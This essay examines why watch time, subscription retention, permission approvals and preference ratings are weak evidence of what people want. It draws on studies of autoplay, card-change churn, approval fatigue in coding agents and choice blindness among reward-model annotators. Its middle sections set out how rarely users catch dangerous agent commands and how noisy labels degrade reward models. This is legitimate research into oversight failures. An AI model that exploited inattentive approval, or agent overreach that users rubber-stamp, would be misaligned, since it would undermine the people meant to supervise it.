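Yang and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, model viewing second by second. In one version, a focused viewer decides each second whether to keep watching, and continues with probability p. If p never changes, the average play lasts p/(1 − p) seconds, which is 99 seconds for p = 0.99. The full model lets p differ between stretches of the video. In a five-day test on long videos, using it raised total watch time by about 5 per cent. The model has no state for a viewer who has stopped deciding, so it counts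 a three-hour play to someone asleep as 10,800 separate decisions to continue.

The model from Gulevskaia and colleagues predicts the whole distribution of watch times for a video, which could help with the narration. The narration's mean watch time is 19 minutes, but a distribution would show a large group of viewers at five minutes and a small one at three hours. A platform could then rank videos by the chance that somebody watches for more than 15 minutes, which is only 8 per cent for the narration. The platform still couldn't tell whether the small group was asleep, and the lecture would be demoted along with the narration.

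Predicting watch time more accurately doesn't help if the watch time itself is misleading. *DADF* (2026), another recent debiasing framework, is designed for watch-time regression, the task of predicting how long a video will play. If a video plays for three hours while the viewer sleeps, the correct prediction for that task is three hours.

Chang, Montazer and colleagues at Google (2026) come closest to addressing the problem in *Mend the Measurement Gap*. They acknowledge that the same behaviour can come from "genuine enjoyment, passive consumption, or inattention". Their model, which they tested on YouTube Shorts, Google's short-video feed, has two parts. A baseline predicts each signal, such as completion or a like, from the video's length, the context of the session and the user's general habits alone. A second part estimates what the baseline can't explain, and this remainder is meant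 to reflect preference.

If the baseline gives a 90 per cent chance that this user will finish this clip in this session, finishing it is weak evidence of interest. In the usual training arithmetic, the estimate changes in proportion to the gap between the outcome and the prediction. That gap is 0.1 here, compared with 0.7 for a finished play that had a predicted chance of 30 per cent. The second part also separates consumption, active responses, and whether those responses are positive or negative. The final ranking score combines consumption with that positive or negative direction.

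This model could give less credit to a sleeper's plays if the session data included something that predicts sleep, such as a long stretch without a swipe late at night, but the paper doesn't report a test of this. Because the model would be discounting plays in those circumstances rather than detecting sleep, it would also give less credit to videos that people watch keenly in bed. In A/B tests, the model raised a measure of viewer enjoyment by 2.67 per cent. This is more relevant evidence than a rise in minutes watched, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from handling inattention and how much from correcting for video length.

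### Turning autoplay off

If autoplay adds playback that people wouldn't have chosen, watch time should fall when autoplay is off. Brennan Schaffner and colleagues tested this on Netflix in *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (2024). In the summer of 2023, they recruited 76 moderate to heavy users in the United States who had never switched autoplay off. Half, chosen at random, turned it off for 10 to 17 days, while the others left it on. A browser extension checked the setting.

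Participants then requested their viewing histories from Netflix and gave them to the researchers. Schaffner and colleagues compared each group's viewing during the study with its viewing over similar periods in the previous six months, when participants had watched about 50 minutes a day. Both groups watched more during the study, perhaps because taking part made them think about Netflix, but viewing rose by 21 minutes a day less in the group without autoplay than in the control group. Sessions in the group without autoplay were also 17.6 minutes shorter relative to the control group, and the gaps between episodes or films were about 24 seconds longer. The time between sessions did not change detectably.

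Because the groups were random, one is unlikely to have liked Netflix's shows so much less than the other. The difference in minutes came from a setting, but a recommender trained on these logs would still have weaker evidence of interest from the group that had to press a button.

The experiment can't distinguish sleeping viewers from awake ones who kept watching because the next episode had started. Schaffner and colleagues acknowledge that the histories don't show whether someone had left the room or fallen asleep. In response to an open question about their use of Netflix, six participants mentioned relaxing or falling asleep to it. Others used it as background for gaming or crochet, and one played a children's series for their dog.

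A rough calculation suggests that sleep accounts for only part of the 21 minutes. If the "Are you still watching?" prompt limits a typical unattended run to about 90 minutes on a smart television, where most participants usually watched, the average participant would have to fall asleep in front of Netflix at least once every four or five days to account for all 21 minutes. Some people do, but viewers who were awake and let another episode play, and people who were busy with something else, probably contributed too. One participant said that without autoplay they often didn't start the next episode if they were up and cleaning.

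Some of the extra viewing was wanted. Before the study, all the participants had automatic play on, though 62 per cent disagreed with statements in favour of it. Afterwards, about a third of those who had turned it off planned to leave it off, but about half planned to turn it back on. Most of that half gave convenience as the reason, and one person liked not having to get out of bed to find the remote. Schaffner told UChicago News, for *UChicago scientists study the hidden cost of Netflix's autoplay*, that the five-second countdown is "hardly enough time" for viewers to reconsider why they came, but some viewers evidently don't want to reconsider.

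The study was small and short, and its participants used Netflix more than most people, so its exact figures may not apply elsewhere. But it provides experimental evidence that a default setting can change watch time substantially while the catalogue and the audience stay the same.

### Why platforms still use watch time

Signals other than watch time are scarce. On the app that Saket and colleagues studied, there were about 11 likes, 8 favourites and 3 shares for every 100 successful video plays, and only one comment for every 2,500. A new video may get hundreds of plays before anyone comments on it.

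Watch time is also harder for an uploader to fake than a click. A video with a misleading thumbnail can get a click from someone who leaves five seconds later, and Covington and colleagues preferred watch time partly because ranking by clicks promoted such videos. When YouTube first used watch time in its recommendations, views immediately fell by 20 per cent. The company accepted the drop because it believed the change gave viewers more value, though it acknowledged that "not all watchtime is equal".

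Watch time is still easy to produce without any interest. *Efficient Data Retrieval and Comparative Bias Analysis of Recommendation Algorithms for YouTube* (2025) describes tests in which researchers let each YouTube Short play for a fixed period, such as 3 or 60 seconds, regardless of its content. The recommendations varied with the playing time. When the researchers played every video in full, YouTube began to insert an advertisement at every fifth position. Someone who falls asleep while videos keep playing can look similarly receptive.

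Despite these problems, watch time often rises and falls with interest. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) reports a Netflix experiment that tested recommendations designed to be more relevant to each member. Viewing hours rose by 0.37 per cent and the number of different titles people played by 1.2 per cent. The increase in titles supports the link with interest, because a night of unattended episodes from a single series would add many hours but only one title.

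Watch time is more closely related to dislike than to liking. Saket and colleagues trained recommenders on six different watch-time labels and checked whether the scores predicted other behaviour. The models scored liked videos above the rest in 55 to 59 per cent of comparisons and skipped videos below the rest in 70 to 75 per cent, where chance would give 50 per cent in both cases. Part of this difference is circular, since a skip is itself a short play. But it is also to be expected, because a viewer has to be awake and do something to leave after five seconds, whereas a long play can continue without them. Chang and colleagues point out that even a quick exit is ambiguous, because the viewer may have got what they wanted or be searching for something else.

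## Retention: staying because leaving takes attention

Companies use the word "retention" for three measures: how many subscribers keep paying, how many users come back to an app, and how many viewers stay to the end of a video clip. The last is a form of watch time, so sleeping viewers inflate it in the ways already described. Sleep doesn't inflate the other two, but people can still renew a subscription or return to an app without deciding to.

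### How a worthless service keeps subscribers

Someone might join a streaming service for one drama, finish it and get nothing more from the service. Their subscription renews by default, so to stop paying they have to notice the charge or remember the subscription, decide that it isn't worth the price, and find out how to cancel. If they stall at any of these steps, the company counts them as retained, just like a member who watches something every night.

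Suppose each subscriber to a worthless service has a 15 per cent chance of reconsidering each month and always cancels when they do. The service then keeps 85 per cent of these subscribers from one month to the next. They stay for 6.7 months on average (1/0.15), and 14 per cent of them (0.85¹²) are still paying after a year. This rate is realistic. In *Sophisticated Consumers with Inertia*, Miller, Sahni and Strulov-Shlain (2026) estimated that newspaper subscribers who would rather not have their subscription have an 85 per cent chance each month of failing to cancel it.

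A company can raise retention in this model, and get what looks like a great result in an A/B test, without improving anything. If it stops emailing subscribers before each payment and their chance of reconsidering drops to 0.10, the average stay rises to ten months and the share still subscribed after a year doubles to 28 per cent.

### What happens when a payment card changes

To measure how much retention depends on inertia, researchers need a moment when doing nothing ends the subscription. *Selling Subscriptions* (Einav, Klopack and Mahoney, 2025) uses the replacement of payment cards. When a card expires or goes missing, the new one has a different expiry date and security code, so the subscriber usually has to enter the details again. A subscriber who does nothing then loses the subscription, which until then had renewed automatically.

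Their data came from a large American card network and covered August 2017 to December 2021. They studied ten popular services, which they were not allowed to name, in categories that included entertainment, security and newspapers. They followed about 635,000 subscriptions for two years, choosing accounts whose card changed 6, 12 or 18 months after sign-up.

In ordinary months, the share of the original subscribers still paying fell by 2 percentage points on average. In the two months around a card change, it fell by 8 points a month. The drop appeared at all ten services, though its size varied a lot. Grocery and petrol spending on the same accounts soon returned to its earlier level, so a general move to other cards while people waited for the new one is unlikely to explain the drop.

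Einav and colleagues then fitted a model in which the benefit of a subscription, minus its price, drifts up and down over time. Each month the subscriber is attentive with probability λ, and an attentive subscriber cancels if the net benefit is negative. Otherwise the subscription renews. In the month after a card change, λ is 1. For other months, the estimates of λ averaged 0.18 across the ten services and ranged from 0.045 to 0.50.

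The table puts these estimates into the simpler model above, where the subscriber never benefits from the service again.

| Monthly chance of reconsidering | Average stay | Still paying after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.045 (least attentive of the ten services) | 22 months | 58% | 33% |
| 0.15 (newspaper experiment) | 6.7 months | 14% | 2% |
| 0.18 (average of the ten services) | 5.6 months | 9% | 1% |
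| 0.50 (most attentive of the ten services) | 2 months | Almost none | Almost none |

A one-year retention rate of 58 per cent would therefore be poor evidence of value at the service with the least attentive subscribers, because a worthless product could achieve it. At the service with the most attentive subscribers, the same rate would mean that most of the people still paying had several times thought about leaving and stayed.

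Inattention raised the services' revenue by 87 per cent on average, compared with what they would have earned if every subscriber had been attentive every month. The effect ranged from 14 per cent at one service to 230 per cent at another, where the average subscriber stayed for 14.2 months instead of 3.9.

A rival model fits the data nearly as well. In it, subscribers notice every payment but keep paying because cancelling is a chore. The average effect on revenue is even larger in this model, at 120 per cent. Einav and colleagues suspect that inattention matters more, but they concede that card data can't separate the two explanations.

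The difference affects what a cancellation means. If entering card details is a chore, some of the people who left after a card change were getting a little value from the service, but not enough to make them enter the new details. About a fifth of the accounts that lapsed for two months or more came back during the study, so some of the people who left probably did value the service. In *Discussion*, his comments on the card study, Strulov-Shlain takes the harsher view that much of sellers' revenue comes from people who would rather not be their customers. Usage records would help settle this, but the card network had none.

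The revenue estimates also treat the original group of subscribers as fixed. If people foresee that they will forget to cancel, some won't sign up, and the company will gain less from inertia than estimated.

### An experiment with automatic renewal

Miller and colleagues tested whether people foresee it. Between May and August 2018, about 1.39 million readers who reached the paywall of a large European newspaper saw a randomly chosen trial offer. Some trials turned into a paid subscription unless the reader cancelled, and others ended unless the reader renewed. The trials lasted two or four weeks and were either free or cost €0.99, while the full price was €34.99 a month. To cancel, readers had to phone, write, email or use a contact page.

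During the trial period, 35 per cent fewer readers subscribed when the offer renewed automatically. But over the next few months, readers who had seen the auto-renewing offer spent 20 to 38 per cent more days subscribed. That difference shrank as people got round to cancelling, and it disappeared after about a year. By 20 months after the trials, 23 per cent fewer of the readers who had seen the auto-renewing offer had ever subscribed.

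According to the newspaper's web records, more than half of the subscribers who stayed on after an auto-renewing trial did not visit the site in the following two weeks. As a group, those who stayed on viewed 62 per cent fewer pages than readers who had actively renewed. Two weeks is a short window, and some subscribers may have been on holiday, but that probably doesn't explain why more than half didn't visit.

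Looking only at people who took a trial would have misled a manager. In that group, the rate of conversion to at least a month of paid subscription was 1,200 per cent higher with automatic renewal. This comparison leaves out readers put off by the offer and those who turned down a trial that would have ended by default but later subscribed under another contract. During the study, the newspaper's cumulative revenue remained about 2.5 cents per reader higher with automatic renewal, although the difference was no longer statistically significant by month 16.

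The researchers estimate that nearly half of readers are prone to inertia and that more than 80 per cent of those readers know it. Their awareness makes inertia less profitable than the card study alone suggests, but it doesn't make retention a better measure of value, because people who know they forget to cancel still forget.

Forgetting may also depend on how long the trial lasts. Nguyen (2025), in *Trial Length, Pricing, and Rationally Inattentive Customers*, models people who know exactly what a subscription is worth to them but have to spend mental effort to remember the cancellation date. Their attention fades as the trial goes on, so a longer trial brings in more money from people who forget. In the newspaper experiment, four-week trials led to somewhat more subscribing afterwards than two-week trials did. But this also happened when trials ended by default, which forgetting can't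 explain. Some readers may have needed the extra two weeks to find out they liked the paper.

### Accounts that nobody uses

A company can usually see when a paying customer has stopped using its product. TV Tonight's *Netflix to cancel inactive accounts* (2020) reports that in May 2020 Netflix began asking such members whether they wanted to stay. It asked those who had watched nothing in the year since they joined or nothing for more than two years, and cancelled their memberships if they didn't reply. According to the company's announcement, which Cord Cutters reproduced in *Netflix says it'll help cancel your inactive account for you*, a few hundred thousand accounts were inactive, less than 0.5% of members.

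Netflix's figure covers only members who have been inactive for two years, so it is compatible with very different numbers of people who pay for a month and watch nothing. If people stop watching at a steady rate and 15 per cent of those who have stopped cancel each month, only about one in fifty of the members who are paying without watching will have been inactive for two years. With the lowest attention estimate from the card study, the share would be one in three.

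Regulators have pushed other companies in the same direction. In January 2022, Microsoft agreed with Britain's competition authority to contact Xbox members who were still paying but had not used their membership for a long time, according to Bloomberg Government's *U.K. CMA Secures Changes to Microsoft Xbox Subscriptions* (2022). Microsoft would eventually stop charging those who still didn't use it. Sony made the same promise for PlayStation Plus that April, according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

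The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed in November, would also cover people who still use a service. A free trial would become a paid contract only if the customer received a reminder and actively agreed, as Nordqvist (2026) explains in *EU proposal would require consent before a free trial becomes a paid*. Companies would also have to notify customers before every automatic renewal, according to Bergmann (2026) in *EU plant Digital Fairness Act*. The European Parliament and the member states still have to negotiate the text, which could take years.

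These two rules would change retention figures in different ways. Active agreement turns the first payment into a decision, so the share of trial users who pay would become much better evidence of interest. A renewal notice only makes people more likely to reconsider, and those who ignore the email would still count as retained.

Einav and colleagues estimate that if subscribers had to make an active choice every six months, the extra revenue from inattention would fall by 45 per cent. They don't recommend asking for that choice every month, because automatic renewal is convenient for people who want the service. For digital products, they suggest asking only when an account has been dormant for some time.

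### Coming back without deciding to

Free apps have no subscription payments to track, so their developers usually measure retention by return visits. A typical measure is the share of users who open the app at least once in a given day or week. Users have to do something to be counted, but it can take very little attention. A person can tap a notification just to clear it, or open an app out of habit while waiting for a lift. They count as a returning user even if they close the app four seconds later.

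Notifications can more than double how often a user opens an app. If a user has their own reason to open it on 20 per cent of days, and notifications bring them in on 30 per cent of the remaining days, they open it on 44 per cent of days in total. A second user who has no reason of their own to open the app, but responds to notifications in the same way, opens it on 30 per cent of days.

The two users are even harder to tell apart in a weekly count. The first has a 98 per cent chance of opening the app at least once in seven days and the second has a 92 per cent chance, so they would appear almost equally loyal. The same problem would arise for a chatbot whose developer made daily return a target.

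Some unplanned visits are useful. A notification may carry a message from a friend, and somebody who checks the weather every morning out of habit still finds out whether to take an umbrella. A streak, a running count of consecutive days of use, can help a person keep up with a language course they care about. It can also bring them back at midnight for one token exercise so that the count doesn't reset. Under the EU proposal, according to Bergmann, companies could keep streaks, endless scrolling and autoplay but would have to let people switch them off. Critics say this leaves the burden on users. An off switch would at least give developers a group of people who return without a streak to protect, though people who look for the switch are unlikely to be typical.

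The experiments on subscriptions and autoplay give some indirect evidence about habit. When Schaffner and colleagues had people turn off autoplay on Netflix, sessions became shorter but the time between them did not change detectably. Autoplay seems to have kept people watching without bringing them back more often. Miller and colleagues ruled out strong habit formation at the newspaper. Few of the extra people who tried it because of a cheaper or longer offer kept subscribing, and those who stayed through automatic renewal hardly read it. Neither study tested notifications, and people have fewer reasons to check a newspaper site every hour than a social network.

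### Is long-run retention harder to inflate?

Defenders of retention argue that it is much harder to inflate than clicks or watch time. A misleading thumbnail can attract a click, and a sleeping viewer can add hours of playback, but a member who stays for two years has had many chances to leave and has paid each time. This is a good reason to prefer retention to watch time, and the newspaper experiment supports it, because all the additional full-price subscribers gained through automatic renewal eventually cancelled.

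But it took about a year for their departure to cancel out the early gain. If the newspaper had stopped its test after six months and chosen the offer with more subscription days per month, it would have picked automatic renewal. Product teams rarely want to wait a year for a result, so they often use early behaviour or surveys to predict who will stay. If the early behaviour is watch time, the data again include viewers who were asleep.

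How long subscribers must stay before retention suggests they want the service depends on how often they reconsider. If they have a 0.15 chance of reconsidering each month, only 2 per cent of those who get nothing from the service are left after two years, so nearly everyone still paying by then probably wants it. If the chance is 0.045, a third of them are left, and two-year retention is much weaker evidence. A card change or a renewal that needs a click makes people decide at a known time, so a company could compare retention just before and just after it and treat the drop as a rough upper limit on how many had been staying through inertia.

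For retention to show that people like a service, leaving also has to be easy, and they need somewhere else to go. Readers who had to phone or write to the newspaper to cancel may have stayed another month because they dreaded the call. If only one service shows a team's matches, a fan may keep paying for years while disliking everything else about it. Their renewal is good evidence that they want the football, but not that the service's recommendations kept them subscribed.

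## Approval: clicks and ratings given without reading

Approvals are not necessarily better evidence of what people want than subscription renewals, even though an approval requires someone to press a button or choose a rating and a renewal requires no action. Pressing a button takes little attention, and someone who sees the same button dozens of times a day can start pressing it without reading the text above it.

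Some of the best data on approval without reading comes from coding agents, which are AI systems that write software by editing files and running commands on the user's computer. Many of them ask for permission before doing anything that could cause damage. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97 per cent of these requests. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 per cent and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By contrast, users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presents for whole pieces of work.

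To test whether people read permission requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

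Only 143 testers (13.6 per cent) blocked the command. The rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it came after 50 or more other requests.

### How much one approval tells us

An approval is evidence of safety only if people are more likely to approve a safe command than a dangerous one. By Bayes' rule,

odds of safety after approval = odds before × P(approve if safe) / P(approve if dangerous)

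The testers approved the dangerous command 86.4 per cent of the time. Anthropic did not report how often they approved harmless commands, but even if they approved all of them, an approval would multiply the odds that a command is safe by only 1/0.864, or about 1.16. If one command in 100 is dangerous, approval would then lower the chance of danger from 1 per cent to about 0.87 per cent. After 50 requests, the factor is at most 1/0.95, or about 1.05, and approval would lower the chance only to 0.95 per cent.

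The real factors are probably lower, because people also refuse some harmless commands. If the testers refused 3 per cent of those, an approval would multiply the odds that a command is harmless by 1.12 on average and by 1.02 late in a session. A refusal would be stronger evidence, multiplying the odds of danger by about 4.5 on average, but only by 1.7 after 50 requests.

A developer can learn more by pooling many people's answers. If 100 testers see the same dangerous command, about 14 will refuse it, which should stand out. Late in a session, the developer would have to distinguish a refusal rate of 5 per cent from an ordinary rate of perhaps 3 per cent. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference, the developer would need about 1,500 answers for each kind of command.

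Pooling doesn't correct for when a request appears. Suppose an agent usually asks to delete files at the end of a job. Users will be tired of requests by then and will approve more deletions than they would have at the start. A system trained on the log would underestimate how much people mind deletions, much as a recommender overestimates how much people like the shows they play in bed.

Repeated approvals from one person can mislead in a similar way. Ten independent approvals could multiply the odds of safety by as much as 4.3. But somebody who clicks by habit would have approved all ten whatever they contained, so the tenth click adds no evidence of safety. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, advise designers not to treat repeated approvals as stable preferences.

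### Is it really inattention?

The 97 per cent approval rate is, by itself, weak evidence that users approve requests without reading them. A perfectly careful user would approve the same share if 97 of every 100 requests were harmless, and Anthropic acknowledges that most requests are probably for safe, routine commands.

The comparison with plans is also weaker than it looks. A plan contains many decisions, and a user may reject it because they prefer another approach or have just thought of something to add. A request to run one command gives them much less to disagree with, especially if they have already accepted the plan it belongs to. The 39 per cent shows that users will say no when they see a reason to, but not that they would reject more commands if they read them.

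The controlled study is better evidence because every tester saw a command that deserved a refusal. But the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2 per cent of software practitioners said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. The testers may therefore have been less careful than developers whose own work was at risk. But they also knew someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful.

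The fall from 17 to 5 per cent suggests habit, since a tester's understanding of commands is unlikely to get worse over 50 requests. However, each tester met only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. People who approve everything quickly may also get through more requests in a session. If the command's position was not random, the testers who met it late could have included more of these people, which would explain some of the fall.

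Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish the result. It was announcing that an automated check would replace most permission requests by default, and it chose the dangerous commands that made the old method look weak. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about the announcement, Willison (2026) accepted that "confirmation fatigue" is real but wanted more independent confirmation of the company's security claims.

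Developers' own accounts support the idea that attention fades. Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about permission requests, 47.7 per cent said they read them carefully, 33.6 per cent that they skim them and 20.6 per cent that they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". These are self-reports, and people may well overstate how carefully they read.

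Anthropic found that 62 per cent of users had either switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands in Bash, a program that runs typed instructions. After that click, later commands run without any decision from the user. Some of these users may still be supervising the agent. In an earlier Anthropic study, experienced users let the agent proceed without approval more often but also interrupted it more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*.

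### Requests that careful readers can't judge

People can also read a request carefully and still approve something harmful, if the request leaves out what they need to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of AI agents mishandling files. In 31 of them, the user had approved a request that displayed a command but not its effects. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

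Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much it helps to give users better information. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file, which seems fine unless the user knows that the agent copied raw invoice data into it several steps earlier.

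Each of 80 volunteers judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Those who saw a conventional prompt approved 55.0 per cent of the unsafe requests and 91.7 per cent of the harmless ones. Another group, who saw the user's original restriction, the relevant earlier steps and a statement of the action's combined effect, approved 24.2 per cent of the unsafe requests and 85.8 per cent of the harmless ones. Better information therefore cut approvals of unsafe requests by more than half, but it also slightly reduced approvals of harmless ones.

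Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied people who did not work in software. As part of a larger experiment, 34 of them supervised an agent through a simulated day and approved or refused each of its 18 actions, which the prompts described in plain language. They approved 94.1 per cent of the actions the task required and 40.3 per cent of those that went beyond it, such as reading private messages.

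| Study and prompt | Approved when acceptable | Approved when not | An approval multiplies the odds by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, all testers | 100% (assumed) | 86.4% | At most 1.16 |
| Anthropic, after 50 requests | 100% (assumed) | About 95% | At most 1.05 |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 91.7% | 55.0% | 1.7 |
| Hossain and colleagues, organised evidence | 85.8% | 24.2% | 3.5 |
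| Yan, every action approved by hand | 94.1% | 40.3% | 2.3 |

The two independent studies suggest that approvals can carry more information than they did in Anthropic's test, but their conditions were favourable. Participants answered only 12 or 18 requests, and a large share of those deserved a refusal, which probably kept participants suspicious. Developers, by contrast, may see hundreds of harmless requests for every dangerous one.

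The studies also differ in what counts as a bad approval. Yan's participants could reasonably have wanted some of the agent's extra actions. For example, 30 of the 34 let it phone the airport to confirm a flight, though nobody had asked it to. Few people, by contrast, would want a clearly dangerous command to run.

### Choices that people don't notice changing

Chatbot developers collect thumbs-up clicks from users. They also pay annotators to choose the better of two replies, and train reward models on those choices. Comparing replies takes more effort than approving a command, so one might expect annotators to know what they chose.

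In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 paid participants, recruited through the website Prolific, each compare 20 pairs of AI replies. After ten of these choices, participants had to explain their decision on a page that showed only one reply. In six cases, it was the reply they had chosen. In the other four, the page showed the reply they had rejected and told them it was the one they had chosen.

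The annotators objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91 per cent went undetected, and 39 of the 50 annotators missed all four of their swaps. One annotator had chosen a reply that used the planet Venus to explain why people call Lucifer the morning star. The page then replaced it with a reply that described Lucifer as a planet, and the annotator praised the new reply's "specific and accurate information".

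Psychologists use the term choice blindness for people's failure to notice that the option they chose has been swapped for another. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) explains that psychologists have found this in many settings, and that people often invent reasons for the choice they didn't make. Some come to like the substituted option more.

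The experiment doesn't show that nine in ten choices were careless, because the swap came after the choice. Noticing it depended on remembering a short, unfamiliar text without seeing the two replies side by side. People can compare two replies carefully and forget the details a moment later, particularly if the replies are about equally good.

The written explanations are more revealing. In 34.5 per cent of the swapped cases, the explanation matched the reply the annotator had originally chosen, although a different one was on the screen. These people had evidently read the original well enough to remember something about it. In another 21 per cent, the explanation matched the substituted reply. A further 35.5 per cent of explanations, such as "Good response. I like it", were too vague to match either. Some of these may have come from people who had barely read the replies, and others from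 people who disliked writing explanations.

Some annotators may also have noticed a swap and kept quiet. Nine never objected during the task but described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. A paid worker might assume the website had made a mistake, or worry that complaining would cost them their fee. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) measured pupil dilation to look for unreported detection. Wu accepts that such detection may explain some of the missed swaps.

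How often people notice a swap also depends on the material. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, 60 people chose between photographs of faces. They detected 34 per cent of swaps when the faces were neutral and 18 per cent when they were sad. The same people took part in both conditions, so their general carefulness can't explain the difference.

The 91 per cent is not an error rate for labels, because in ordinary annotation nobody swaps the replies and the log records the original choice. Wu's annotators agreed with the existing labels on these pairs only 56.1 per cent of the time, when tossing a coin would give 50. That is a more direct sign of a problem with the labels, though some of the disagreement may come from close pairs and differences in taste.

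### What wrong labels do to a reward model

Wu also tested how many wrong labels a reward model can tolerate, using a public dataset of about 160,000 pairs of chatbot conversations. He randomly reversed the labels on 10, 20, 30 or 50 per cent of the pairs, then trained two reward models on each version, one with 86 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and one with 2 billion.

The margin, m, is a reward model's score for the first of two replies minus its score for the second. Training treats 1/(1 + e^(−m)) as the probability that an annotator prefers the first reply. If 90 per cent of annotators prefer it, the best margin is about 2.2. Reversing 10 per cent of the labels at random lowers the apparent share to 82 per cent and the best margin to 1.5. With 30 per cent reversed, the best margin is 0.66, and with 50 per cent it is zero.

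Developers often check a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs in which it gives the preferred reply the higher score. Accuracy depends only on whether the margin is above zero, so in this example the model would rank the pair correctly until half the labels were wrong, even as the margin shrank.

The trained models behaved much like this. The smaller model's average margin halved when 16.3 per cent of labels were wrong, and the larger model's halved at 32.6 per cent. But the smaller model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points when 10 per cent of labels were wrong, and by 4.5 points when 30 per cent were. A developer who looked only at accuracy might not notice a problem.

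Some pairs changed order, which matters more than a smaller margin. With 10 per cent of labels reversed, the smaller model disagreed on 11 per cent of pairs with the version trained on the original labels. Accuracy stayed almost the same because gains on some pairs offset most of the losses on others. Some of this disagreement might appear between any two training runs, but it rose to 20 per cent of pairs when 30 per cent of labels were reversed.

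As the labels became less informative, scores also began to follow the length of the reply. The correlation between score and length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30 per cent reversed. With 50 per cent reversed, the labels contained no information, and the correlation dropped back to 0.15 because the scores had bunched together near zero. But the model still tended to rank longer replies higher, and the rank correlation, which considers only the order of the scores, reached its highest value of 0.39.

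Wu then had a chatbot write 64 replies to each of 200 prompts and used the reward models to pick the highest-scoring reply. The replies picked by a model trained on half-reversed labels were no better than random ones, according to scores from a model trained on the original labels. But the first model's own scores for its picks still rose as it had more replies to choose from, which would have looked like improvement without another measure.

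An annotator who clicks at random still chooses the better reply half the time, so if 30 per cent of labels come from random clicking, about 15 per cent are wrong. Given the percentages above, the smaller model's margin would therefore halve if roughly a third of labels came from random clicks, and the larger model's if about two thirds did.

Real inattention is unlikely to be this random. Someone who glances at two replies and picks the longer one makes errors that all favour length, and the reward model can learn that rule. Errors may also be more common on close pairs. When Wu reversed only the 30 per cent of pairs with the smallest margins, the signal almost disappeared, but it largely survived when he reversed the 30 per cent with the largest. Reversing every close pair is harsher than real carelessness, since careless annotators would get about half of them right.

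The experiments used fairly small models and a single dataset. Commercial reward models typically have at least 7 billion parameters, and they may tolerate more wrong labels, as the larger of Wu's two models did. The percentages also include only the errors Wu added, not those already in the dataset.

### Ratings with no preference behind them

An annotator can read every word and still have no view about which rating to give. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) connects this problem to research on opinion polls. In 1964 Philip Converse found that when people answered the same political questions months apart, their answers on several issues were close to random. Many of them apparently had no opinion but answered because someone had asked. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

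Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar answers in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies. They found 44 cases in which one person rated identical replies to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They sorted these cases by the apparent reason for the ratings.

| Type of answer | Example of what the person rated | Ratings | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: no preference | A greeting in reply to "Hello" | 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
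| Constructed preference: a judgement formed on the spot | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artefact: confusion or careless reading | A reply that only repeats the user's question | 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine preference that is not yet settled | A reply that agrees with a political statement | 63 and 85 | 1 |

Ghafouri and colleagues selected these cases for being inconsistent, so the counts don't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general. They also sorted the cases by their own judgement of whether anyone could have a stable preference about a given reply. Even a greeting, which seems an easy case, might please someone one day and annoy them another.

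Researchers can check whether a person answers consistently when the question is effectively the same. They can repeat an item later, reword it, reverse the order of two replies, or ask about several items that involve the same value. A changed answer suggests a non-attitude if the item was repeated, or a preference formed on the spot if it was reworded.

These checks can miss habitual clicking, which is often very consistent. A user who approves every command will approve the same command again next week. An annotator who always picks the reply on the left will also pass a repeated test, unless the researcher reverses the order.

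Ghafouri and colleagues studied the effect of wording using PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI would be. The researchers judged that three pairs of requests in the dataset meant the same thing. In 16.7 per cent of cases, a person's ratings of the two requests in a pair differed by more than 30 points. One person rated two requests for ways to push a nuclear reactor past its safety systems at 100 and 0. The average ratings of those two requests were also 15 points apart, so the wording seems to have shifted ratings mostly in one direction, and averaging over more raters would not remove the effect.

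They then examined whether inconsistent raters change the overall verdict. For each person, they compared the variation in ratings within a theme, such as privacy, with the variation across random sets of that person's ratings. The more consistent half of the raters judged requests to be 13.2 points more harmful on average. In simulated panels of five, leaving out the less consistent half changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of requests.

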